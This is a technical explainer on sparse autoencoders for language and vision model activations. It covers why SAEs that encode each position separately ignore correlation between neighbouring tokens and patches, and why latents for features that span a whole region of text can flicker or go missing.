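# Dictionary learning for activations with spatial or temporal correlation structure

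## Sparse autoencoders and activations that depend on their neighbors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognize, such as French text or a bird's blue plumage. The general technique is called dictionary learning, and it is older than its use on neural networks.

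Standard SAEs process each activation vector independently, but the vectors come from text, images and video, where neighboring positions usually share properties. Since late 2025, several research groups have studied what SAEs lose by ignoring this correlation and have built SAEs that take neighboring vectors into account.

### Activations, positions and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models and many vision models, first splits its input into pieces. A text becomes tokens (words or fragments of words), and an image becomes square patches. The network keeps one vector per piece and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. A position is a place in the input, which can be a token, an image patch, a patch in a video frame, or a time step in an agent's run. An activation is the vector the network computes at one position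 and one layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that much of this research uses, an activation has 2,304 numbers, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 such vectors at each of 26 layers.

The individual numbers in an activation vector rarely have a single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks but left open how much of it carries over to large ones.

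*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small calculation to show how features can overlap. In it, a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$ stores two features, each present independently with probability $p$. Reading a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second gives the right answer unless both are present and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$ this readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers half of it at any $p$. Three features can similarly share a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, but they sum to zero if all three are present at equal strength.

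So the scheme works only when few features are present at once. The same condition makes it possible to recover the features because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, a long list of feature values can be worked out from a much shorter vector only if most of the values are zero.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers. An SAE with $M$ latents, where $M$ is usually much larger than $d$, computes

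$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder on the left turns $x$ into a code $f$ of $M$ non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero. The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros. The decoder on the right multiplies each number in the code by its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. These columns form the dictionary. A latent is one coordinate of the code together with its column, and the support at a position is the set of latents active there. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

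Many papers use "feature" both for the latent and for what it is supposed to capture. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) use separate terms for the two. The distinction matters here because one feature may correspond to one latent, several or none.

Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f).$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. $S$ penalizes codes with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Bricken and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the numbers in the code. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the other founding paper of the method, used it too.

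The L1 penalty is easy to optimize, but it biases the code toward zero. Suppose $x$ is exactly $a$ times one dictionary direction of length one. The loss is then $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, $a = 3$ gives $f = 2.5$, and any $a$ below 0.5 gives $f = 0$. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the code and lengthening the dictionary directions to compensate, so researchers hold the directions at length one. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trains SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, rescales the directions to length one after every training batch.

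### TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka

TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) brought to language models, drops the sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the $K$ largest values at each position and sets the others to zero. The researcher controls sparsity directly by choosing $K$, but $K$ is the same at every position, however much or little there is to describe.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, share the budget across a training batch instead. With $n$ activations in the batch, the encoder keeps the $n \times K$ largest values wherever they fall. Say $K = 2$ and the batch holds two positions, one with candidate values 5, 4 and 3, the other with 1, 0.4 and 0.2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 at one position and 1 and 0.4 at the other. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 1. In their trained SAEs some positions used a single latent and others more than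 80. Much of the low end came from the marker that opens every text, where there is almost nothing to encode. After training there may be no batch to share with, so a fixed threshold takes over: the average, across many batches, of the smallest value that survived. (JumpReLU SAEs, the kind in *Gemma Scope*, use thresholds from the start and learn one for each latent.)

The Matryoshka SAE changes the dictionary rather than the selection rule. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$ and require a good reconstruction from the first $m_1$ latents alone, from the first $m_2$ alone, and so on up to the full dictionary:

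$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - (W_{\text{dec}}^{[1:m]} f_{[1:m]} + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert_2^2 .$$

A small auxiliary term keeps latents from going permanently silent. The nesting is meant to reduce absorption, a side effect of sparsity in which a general latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark, so an ordinary SAE can use one fewer active latent per comma by adding the "punctuation" direction to its "comma" latent and turning the "punctuation" latent off on commas. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest dictionary may have no comma latent, so the punctuation latent has to stay active on commas. Shi and colleagues report that nesting cut a standard measure of absorption on Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

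### How researchers score a dictionary

Raw reconstruction error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by the error of a trivial guess. Lieberum and colleagues divide by the error from always guessing the mean activation, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

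Variance explained is one minus the normalized reconstruction error. $L_0$ is the average number of active latents, or nonzero entries in the code, per position. A third common check is to replace the activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in the network and measure how much worse the network predicts the next token.

Papers normalize reconstruction error differently, and for correlated data the choice affects how good an SAE looks. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) report a normalized error of 0.139 and a variance explained of 0.79 for a BatchTopK SAE on web text, which do not add up to one. They argue that the slow-moving, contextual part of the signal dominates normalized error, whereas variance explained responds more to changes from position to position. An SAE that reconstructs the slow part well and the fast part poorly will therefore look better on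 normalized error than on variance explained.

All of these scores are averages over positions, so reordering the positions does not change them if each position keeps its own activation and code. The scores are therefore the same whether one latent stays on through a whole paragraph or two interchangeable latents take turns.

### From an array to a shuffled list

A text of $T$ tokens gives an array of activations with $T$ rows and $d$ columns, and a batch of $B$ texts gives a $B \times T \times d$ array. An image gives an array with one row per patch and $d$ columns. A video adds an axis for frames, so 16 frames of 196 patches each, with 768 numbers per patch, make a $16 \times 196 \times 768$ array. Most patches in a video have neighbors above, below and on both sides, and also in the frames before and after.

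Standard training discards this layout by flattening the array into a list of vectors (3,136 for the video) and mixing them with vectors from other inputs. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million text passages and shuffled them so that every batch included diverse passages. For vision models, Stevens, Chao and colleagues trained on randomly sampled patches in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025). Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in pools of about a million activations and drew batches of 4,096, so a token and the one after it have roughly a 0.4% chance of landing in the same batch. They guessed that a more thorough shuffle would not help much, but did not check. Million-token buffers are still used, as in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

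Shuffling the activations is meant to keep training stable. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that a shuffled buffer keeps highly correlated activations out of the same optimization step. So practitioners have known about the correlation, but have treated it as a problem for optimization.

An SAE is position-wise because no term in its loss links one position to another, which, as Lubana and colleagues prove, amounts to assuming that positions are independent. Shuffling is not the cause. For an L1 or TopK SAE, the loss is a sum with one term per position, so shuffling affects only which terms share a gradient step. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes SAEs whose batches consist of 64 whole sequences of 2,048 tokens, and these also encode every position separately. BatchTopK is a partial exception during training, since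 a large value at one position can push out a small one at another, but in a shuffled batch those positions are mostly unrelated.

### Where the correlation comes from

Some of the correlation between neighboring activations comes from the scenes themselves. A patch usually shows the same surface as the patch beside it, and as the same patch one frame later, because objects and scenes change slowly compared with a camera's frame rate.

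Some of the correlation comes from the size of the things that features describe. A dog covers many patches, and a topic, a language or a writing style runs through many tokens. The latents that Bricken and colleagues studied include ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), all of which come in long runs. Suppose a feature is present at 1% of tokens, in runs that average 50 tokens and start and stop at random. Its lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between its value at one token and its value at the next, is then $1 - 1/(50 \times 0.99)$, or about 0.98. A million tokens of training text would contain about 10,000 tokens with the feature but only about 200 separate runs, so the SAE trains on far fewer independent examples than the token count suggests. This may matter even in ordinary training. Bricken and colleagues list too many tokens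 per passage among the things that seemed to affect how many latents went permanently silent.

Attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions, adds further correlation. At each position, an attention layer takes a weighted average of vectors computed from positions in the text (only the current and earlier ones, in most language models) and adds the result to the activation. Two neighboring tokens that both attend to the name of a story's main character receive similar additions, even if the tokens are "the" and "ran", so their activations can resemble each other more than the words do. Activations also accumulate content as a text goes on. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error in the middle of Gemma 2 9B starts near zero and climbs steeply over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it keeps rising until about the hundredth token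 and then flattens. They speculate that attention has more to draw on once there is more context.

Lubana and colleagues measured how much of an activation's variance lies in the span of the preceding activations, and found up to 80% with a window of 500 tokens. Part of that 80% reflects the size of the window rather than correlation between neighbors, because 500 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would capture about 22% of the variance of a vector with no preferred direction.

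*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compares real documents with text spliced together from sentences in unrelated documents. Splicing keeps the continuity within each sentence but destroys the continuity of the document. After a latent became active, later activations stayed aligned with its direction for longer in the real documents than in the spliced ones, so some of this persistence comes from continuity across sentences. How long it lasted varied widely between latents.

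### Missing features and surplus latents

Two complaints about position-wise SAEs are easy to confuse. The first is that the dictionary misses features that the network represents. The second is that the dictionary has more latents than there are features, for instance because several latents divide one feature between them (feature splitting).

A dictionary can have redundant latents, miss features, or both. Suppose a network has three features, "legal text", "comma" and "digit", and a dictionary has five latents. If four of them are variants of "legal text" and the fifth is "comma", the dictionary has more latents than the network has features but still has none for "digit". The number of latents therefore doesn't show whether a dictionary has either fault. *Gemma Scope* contains more than 30 million latents across more than 400 SAEs, and Lieberum and colleagues say that many of them probably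 overlap.

An SAE can explain much of the variance in activations and still miss most of the features that produced them. Shi and colleagues review a test in which Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries of 3,200 latents on them. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary (a cosine similarity above 0.8). TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, so the choice of SAE alone can determine whether features go missing. The artificial data had no correlation of any kind built in, so attributing missing features to correlation between positions requires showing that more go missing with the correlation than without it.

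A remedy for one problem can also leave the other unsolved. For example, a training term that pushes neighboring positions to share latents might merge the four "legal text" latents into one without representing the digits any better.

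## The assumption that positions are independent

Lubana and colleagues show that training a standard position-wise SAE amounts to looking for the most probable codes, assuming that the code at each position is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. They then measure activations in language models and find that neither the independence nor the fixed distribution holds. The derivation is short and essentially correct, but it implies less about a trained SAE's codes than it may seem to, because the data also shape those codes.

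### From the loss to a prior

For a text with $T$ positions, the SAE loss is a sum over positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} S(f_t).$$

To connect this with probability, suppose that the codes are random draws from some distribution $P(f_1, \dots, f_T)$, called the prior. Suppose also that each activation is the decoder's output for its code plus Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ in every coordinate. Someone who sees only the activations can then ask which codes are most probable, and the answer is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the codes given the activations is proportional to the probability of the activations given the codes, times the prior. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the MAP estimate is the set of codes that minimizes

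$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t-\hat{x}_t\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \log P(f_1,\dots,f_T).$$

The squared error comes from the Gaussian noise. Multiplying the expression by $2s^2$ gives the SAE loss, up to a constant, if the prior is

$$P(f_1,\dots,f_T) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{2s^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S(f_t)\Big) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{2s^2}\,S(f_t)\Big).$$

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the prior factors into terms that each involve only one position. Under this prior, the code at one position carries no information about the code at the next. The factors are also all the same function, so every position has the same distribution.

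That distribution depends on the type of SAE. With the L1 penalty, every latent at every position is a separate draw from an exponential distribution, so the latents are independent of one another too. With TopK, every set of $K$ latents is equally likely, and each position's set is drawn independently. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with $K = 20$, two neighboring positions would share $20 \times 20 / 16{,}384$ latents on average, or about 0.02.

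BatchTopK fits the independence assumption less well, because it requires the average number of active latents over a batch to equal $K$. Lubana and colleagues point out that this constraint is also a sum over positions, and conclude that the prior factorizes. But an exact constraint on a sum makes the positions dependent. For example, if two positions must have exactly two active latents between them and one has both, the other has none. The positions become independent only if a fixed penalty per active latent replaces the exact constraint. (One formula in their appendix penalizes each position for departing from $K$, which describes a softened TopK rather than BatchTopK.) The dependence between positions hardly matters in practice when batches are shuffled.

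The number of active latents at a position depends only on the code there, so if the codes are independent draws from a single distribution, these numbers are too. Lubana and colleagues take this to mean that the number of concepts stays roughly constant over a text. That is accurate for TopK, where the number is always $K$. For the other types, the assumption allows the number to vary a great deal and excludes only patterns in the variation, such as an average of 20 active latents at the tenth token and 60 at the thousandth.

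Lubana and colleagues describe existing methods as "implicitly assuming independence (and therefore stationarity)" in the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of their paper. Independence and stationarity are separate properties. A feature that starts and stops at random, with the same probabilities throughout a text, is stationary. If it comes in long runs, though, its values at neighboring tokens are far from independent. The SAE prior has both properties because it is a product of the same function at every position, but evidence against one property need not be evidence against the other.

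### Shuffling the positions

A small example shows this without Bayes' rule. Three copies of a vector $A$ and three of a vector $B$ can be arranged as $AAABBB$, where four of the five adjacent pairs match, or as $ABABAB$, where none do. For any encoder and decoder, the L1 or TopK loss in both arrangements is three times the loss on $A$ plus three times the loss on $B$, so both have the same best dictionary. The same argument works for any number of activations in any order, and for moving activations between texts.

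The shuffling has to come after the network has computed the activations. Shuffling the words of the text beforehand would change the activations themselves.

Not every SAE has this property. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a contrastive loss that rewards similar codes at adjacent tokens. Training loads activations in adjacent pairs and shuffles the pairs. Breaking up the pairs would change the loss, since $AAABBB$ and $ABABAB$ contain different adjacent pairs.

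The example shows that position-wise training ignores order, but not that such training goes wrong when order matters. A year's average temperature, for instance, doesn't depend on the order of the days, and it is still a valid average even though warm days tend to follow warm days. Whether ignoring order does harm depends on what training could have gained by using it.

### Activations as a matrix with dependent rows

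People objected to the independence assumption before the objection was put in Bayesian terms. The activations of a text form a matrix with one row per position, and the rows are clearly dependent. For example, a row from the middle of a long French passage is almost never followed by a row from the middle of a long Korean one. Someone who had to compress many of these matrices, without being told what they were, would soon notice such regularities, so compressing each row separately would be a strange choice.

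Encoding each position separately can be wasteful. Suppose a 100-token text is in one of ten languages and switches language at most once. There are 8,920 possible language patterns, so about 13 bits are enough to record which one occurred. Recording the language separately at each token takes 3.3 bits per token, or 332 bits in all.

One reply is that single rows are the right unit of analysis because later layers read them directly. Each transformer layer contains an MLP, a small network whose only input is the activation at one position. A method that combines rows might report a feature that no MLP could read from any single activation.

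This reply is weakened by the attention in later layers, which draws on many rows. An activation can be ambiguous on its own if a later attention layer can resolve the ambiguity with information from elsewhere in the text. If the network had access only to the current row, it would predict each next token from the current token alone, as a bigram model does. Single rows therefore seem right for explaining what an MLP computes at a given position, but they are a less obvious choice for describing what the network represents about a passage.

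### Measurements on language model activations

Lubana and colleagues studied the strength and form of the dependence between positions by measuring activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B on samples from the Pile, a large and varied collection of English text.

Their measure of intrinsic dimension compares different texts at the same position. They scale each activation to length one, take the dot product of the activations for every pair of texts at position $t$, square it, and average over pairs. The inverse of this average is the intrinsic dimension at $t$. It equals 1 if all texts have the same activation, and $k$ if the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions. In both models the intrinsic dimension rose steadily with position. For comparison, they built a stationary surrogate by randomly permuting the positions within each text. This gives every position the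 same mixture of early and late activations, so the surrogate's intrinsic dimension is nearly constant by construction. The comparison shows that the rise in the real data is not an artifact of the estimator.

Lubana and colleagues conclude that activations become denser, meaning that later ones take more concepts to explain. Their measure, intrinsic dimension, does not establish this, because it describes the variety among texts rather than the content of any one activation. If every activation contained exactly one feature, each feature had its own direction, and texts drew on 10 features at the first token and 1,000 at the hundredth, the intrinsic dimension would rise from 10 to 1,000 while the number of features per activation stayed at one. The measure also does not subtract the mean activation. If half of every activation's squared length lies along one shared direction, the intrinsic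 dimension cannot exceed 4, so part of a rise could come from a shared component that shrinks over the course of a text. Later activations could plausibly contain more features, but testing that would require counting the features within each activation.

The evidence on autocorrelation is more direct. Lubana and colleagues took evenly spaced positions and computed the cosine similarity between the activation at each one and the activations 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The similarities at a given lag differed noticeably across the text. The surrogate for this test replaces each similarity with the average for its lag over all positions, which keeps the correlation but removes its dependence on position. The comparison with the surrogate is therefore evidence against stationarity, while the evidence against independence is the similarity between neighboring activations.

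The figure of up to 80% of variance explained by a 500-token context comes from a third analysis. Apart from the effect of the window's size, this figure overstates how predictable activations are, because the method uses the current activation to choose how to combine the 500 earlier ones. Fitting a known activation with earlier ones is easier than predicting it from them. A trained attention module that had to reconstruct activations from a learned mixture of earlier ones explained 29% to 40% of the variance, depending on the kind of text.

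In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured autocorrelation in five models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. They used text from the Pile and Wikipedia. They first subtracted the average activation at each position so that a component common to all texts could not inflate the result. The autocorrelation decayed within a few tokens in the earliest layers, but in the deepest layers it leveled off above zero and stayed there across the whole context.

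To find the source of this plateau, they shuffled the positions within each text. In Gemma 2 2B, the autocorrelation then no longer declined with distance, but the plateau remained. It disappeared when they also subtracted each text's mean activation. The correlation therefore has two sources. One is content shared across a whole text, such as its language or subject, which makes any two of its activations similar regardless of their order. The other depends on the order of the tokens. The autocorrelation that remained after subtracting the text's mean grew through the first half of the network and then roughly leveled off.

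Correlation between activations does not by itself prove that a network represents lasting features. Cagnetta and Acevedo also trained a small transformer on artificial 32-token sentences generated from a tree of hidden symbols. A symbol one level above the tokens governs two of them, a symbol two levels above governs four, and so on. Before training, the activations were already correlated, about equally at all distances, because attention in an untrained network averages over nearly the whole context. During training, that correlation disappeared, and the autocorrelation in the middle layers came to fall in steps, at the distances where the spans of the hidden symbols end. Because Cagnetta and Acevedo had generated the sentences, they could measure how much of the correlation came from the network encoding the same hidden symbol at both positions. That share was between 55% and 95% over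 the distances that the spans cover. This was a single training run on a single artificial grammar, but it suggests that correlation in a trained network can come largely from persistent features.

### Codes can be correlated anyway

These measurements contradict the prior. Even under this prior, an SAE's codes can be dependent across positions, because the MAP estimate also depends on the activations.

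Suppose a dictionary has one latent, and the activation is 3 times its direction where a feature is present and zero elsewhere. With $\lambda = 1$, the L1 penalty shrinks the code from 3 to 2.5 and leaves the zeros unchanged, so the code is a scaled copy of the feature. If the feature comes in long runs with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.98, the code has the same autocorrelation, even though the prior treats the code's values at different positions as independent.

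Trained SAEs behave similarly, at least in part. Cagnetta and Acevedo took SAEs that other groups had trained position by position on the five models, and picked out long stretches of text in which some latent stayed active. They measured how similar the earlier activations in each stretch were to the last one, then removed the contribution of all active latents from the earlier activations. This eliminated 44% to 68% of the autocorrelation, depending on the model and the text. Removing a latent that was active at the start of the stretch but did not last eliminated less than 1%. Because they chose stretches in which a latent persisted, the percentages need not hold for text in general. The results do show that position-wise codes can carry much of the correlation that the prior leaves out.

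The L1 prior also fails to match the sparsity of actual codes. Under this prior, each latent follows an exponential distribution, and a draw from that distribution is never exactly zero, so a typical code has every latent active. The codes of a trained SAE are nearly all zeros because MAP estimation selects the single most probable code rather than a typical one.

The corollary about sparsity also needs qualifying, because the objection that a fixed number of latents per position cannot match a growing number of features applies in full only to TopK SAEs. If early positions in a text need 20 active latents and later ones need 60, a TopK SAE with $K = 40$ uses too many at the early positions and too few at the later ones. A BatchTopK SAE with the same average can use 20 and 60, and L1 and JumpReLU SAEs have no fixed number per position either. To find out whether these other types follow the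 growth in features, one would have to train an SAE and count its active latents by position.

Position-wise encoding still uses context, because attention makes the activation at the five-hundredth token of a contract depend on the 499 tokens before it. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which proposes SAEs for longer chunks of text, describes the input to a BatchTopK SAE as a "contextualized token state". A "legal text" latent can be active on the word "the" if the network has stored the information that the text is legal at that position. The encoder has access only to the information about earlier text that the network has stored at the current position. It does not receive the activations at neighboring positions, which could confirm or correct a doubtful reading.

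### What the assumption costs

The assumption therefore matters most where the activation at one position leaves the code uncertain. For example, suppose a feature is present at 1% of tokens, in runs that average 50 tokens, and the activation at some token is five times as likely if the feature is present as if it is absent. An idealized detector that considers only this token starts from odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5 to 99, or a probability of about 5%.

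If the detector also uses the previous token, the same activation can lead to opposite conclusions. If the feature was present at that token, it has a 98% chance of continuing, so the starting odds are 49 to 1 and the final probability is above 99%. If the feature was absent there, the final probability is about 0.1%. When the evidence is overwhelming, say a million to one, the probability exceeds 99% in all three cases and the previous token makes almost no difference.

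An SAE has the same problem with features whose signal is weak at some positions, although it does not compute these probabilities. The latent for such a feature may turn off in the middle of a region where the feature is still present. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that latents for conceptual features commonly activate at scattered positions rather than varying smoothly.

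Treating positions as independent also causes a problem when two codes reconstruct an activation almost equally well. Small differences in error or sparsity at that position then determine which code has the lower loss, even if one of them would match the codes at neighboring positions. Lubana and colleagues also argue that too small a budget forces the set of active latents to change between nearby activations, which could increase the number of latents a dictionary needs.

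Assuming that positions are independent seems to increase reconstruction error only slightly. Luo and colleagues took trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and added the previous token's code to the reconstruction of the current activation, with a fitted weight for each latent. On held-out text, this removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the error in Pythia-160M and about 0.4% in Gemma 2 2B. Codes from unrelated text gave no improvement, so the gain came from the real context.

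These percentages probably underestimate what neighboring positions could contribute, since each latent could only carry its own earlier value forward along its own direction. They also cover only the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. An SAE that uses latents on the same lasting feature at every position may reconstruct that feature well, leaving little of it in the error. The repeated activations would still count toward the SAE's sparsity limit, but this experiment could not detect that effect.

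## Why features that hold over a whole region are missed or flicker

A feature such as "legal text" holds over a whole region of the input, often hundreds of tokens long. A position-wise SAE can fail to show it in three ways. The dictionary may have no latent for the feature. It may have one that flickers, turning on and off even though the feature holds throughout the region. Or the feature may be spread across many latents, so that it can be detected only by reading them together.

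Researchers have proposed two main causes. The sparsity penalty applies again at every position in the region, and a few short token sequences appear extremely often in the training data. Simple calculations suggest that neither the length of a region nor the frequency of short sequences is enough to explain the failures. A feature's strength at each position, relative to everything else the SAE must reconstruct there, seems to matter more.

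### Telling the three cases apart

Telling these cases apart takes labeled text, such as contracts mixed with other documents, and a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts the label from the numbers at one position. The probe should start with the raw activations. If it cannot find the feature at some position, the network may not represent it there, and a latent that is off at that position has missed nothing. Where the probe does find the feature, the SAE's code separates the cases:

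| | Probe on all latents | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Fails | Unrelated to the region |
| Flickering | Works at least where the latent is on | On at some positions in the region, rarely outside it |
| Spread out | Works | Too weak a guide on its own |

A dictionary without a "French" latent may still have latents for "le", "dans" and other common French words. A probe that combines them can detect French fairly well, although it will be less accurate at tokens that have no such latent.

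*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* describes probes of this kind on Gemma 2 2B, which took as input the raw activation, all of an SAE's latents, or only the best 1, 5, 10 or 20 latents. The probes predicted the subject of an exam question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did clearly worse than the paper's temporal SAEs on subject and question, and about equally well on part of speech. All of these SAEs encode one activation at a time, so the activations must have contained information about the subject that the BatchTopK and Matryoshka codes lost or made harder to read. But the scores are averaged over positions, so we cannot tell from them whether the relevant latents were absent or flickering.

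For a latent that seems to flicker, it helps to look at the activation in the gaps. Luo and colleagues use the projection $p_t$, the dot product of the activation at position $t$ with the latent's direction. The projection is higher than average where the latent is on, and they measure how much of this rise remains $\tau$ tokens later:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+\tau} \mid \text{on at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[p_t]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_t \mid \text{on at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[p_t]}.$$

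A value of 1 means the whole rise remains, and 0 means the projection is back to its average. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the median was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens of a real document. In text spliced together from unrelated sentences, it reached zero well before that. The decline roughly followed a power law, and each doubling of the distance removed about 20% of the remaining rise in real documents and about 46% in spliced text.

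These averages include later positions where the latent is on again, so they do not establish that the latent flickers. A stricter test would use only positions where the latent is off between two positions where it is on. If the projection stays high there, the feature is probably still present. Absorption could produce the same pattern, though. A "legal text" latent may be off at "plaintiff" because the "plaintiff" latent's direction already includes the legal-text direction.

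It is harder to show that a latent is missing altogether. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* gives the example of a chatbot that wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95 (it is 88). The 128 latents of a position-wise SAE with the largest total activation over the answer included some for digits and arithmetic but none for incorrect answers. The top 128 of an SAE trained partly on averaged activations did include one, even when that SAE ran token by token, so the activations contained the information. But a latent that flickers has a lower total, so the position-wise SAE may have an "incorrect answer" latent that ranks below the top 128. The researchers also picked the example by hand because the contrast was clear.

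Common scores can also miss flicker. The smoothness score in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* takes each latent's largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation, and averages this over latents, so a latent that turns on once and stays on for 100 tokens can score the same as one that turns on and off 50 times. Counting the switches within a labeled region would distinguish them.

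Researchers usually interpret a latent from texts on which it is active, so they can easily overlook texts where it should activate but doesn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling each latent's activating examples, then checked whether the latent activated on them. Of the latents they tested from a *Gemma Scope* SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of actual examples, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures.

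This test used short, separate texts, so it measured misses between texts rather than flicker within one. It also excluded latents that often stopped responding when their examples were cut to about 20 tokens, so it probably left out many that depend on long context.

Position-wise training sometimes keeps long-lasting features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active very often. Some tracked position in the text, and others were tied to its context. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of these latents from the activations and trained new SAEs, few frequently active latents appeared, which suggests that such latents reflect something in the network.

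### Paying the penalty at every position

A "French" latent that is on for 100 tokens incurs the L1 sparsity penalty 100 times, while a latent for a single word incurs it once. Training should therefore favor local features. It may also turn the "French" latent off wherever the penalty outweighs the benefit, which would produce flicker.

The benefit repeats as well, however. Suppose the other latents are fixed, and let $r$ be the part of the activation along this latent's direction that they leave unexplained. If the latent takes the value $z \ge 0$, the part of the loss that depends on it is

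$$(r - z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the same shrunken value as before, $z = r - \lambda/2$, and the latent is active only if $r$ exceeds $\lambda/2$.

Substituting the best $z$ shows that an active latent lowers the loss by $(r - \lambda/2)^2$. Over a region of $n$ positions with the same $r$, it lowers the loss by

$$n\,(r - \lambda/2)^2.$$

With $r = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the latent reduces the squared error by 8.75 at each position and adds a penalty of 2.5, so the loss falls by 6.25. Over 100 positions the loss falls by 625, whether the feature is active in one run of 100 tokens or equally strongly at 100 scattered tokens. Repetition alone therefore creates no bias against long features.

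The SAE is biased against longer features if they are weaker at each position. Suppose a feature's squared strength adds up to 9 over the whole region. If the feature is concentrated at one position, it has $r = 3$ and the SAE gains 6.25 by representing it. If it is spread evenly over four positions, it has $r = 1.5$ at each and the SAE gains 4 in total. If it is spread evenly over 36 positions, it has $r = 0.5$ at each, which is exactly the threshold, and the SAE gains nothing.

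The original argument is still right that encoding a long-lasting feature again at every position is wasteful. An encoder that could use earlier positions might record "French" once, at the start of the passage, and carry it forward. Position-wise SAEs can't avoid this repetition, but that doesn't mean they favor local features.

### Contributions near the threshold

The threshold explains how a latent can flicker while its feature stays present. Let $\lambda = 1$, and suppose that $r$ is 0.55, 0.45, 0.60, 0.48 and 0.52 over five tokens. The best codes are then 0.05, 0, 0.10, 0 and 0.02, so the latent switches on or off four times although $r$ stays between 0.45 and 0.60.

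Under the L1 penalty these switches are small, because the code approaches zero gradually. A JumpReLU SAE, or a BatchTopK SAE after training, instead keeps the full value of any input above its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and the same five inputs, the code is 0.55, 0, 0.60, 0 and 0.52, so the latent repeatedly disappears and returns at full strength.

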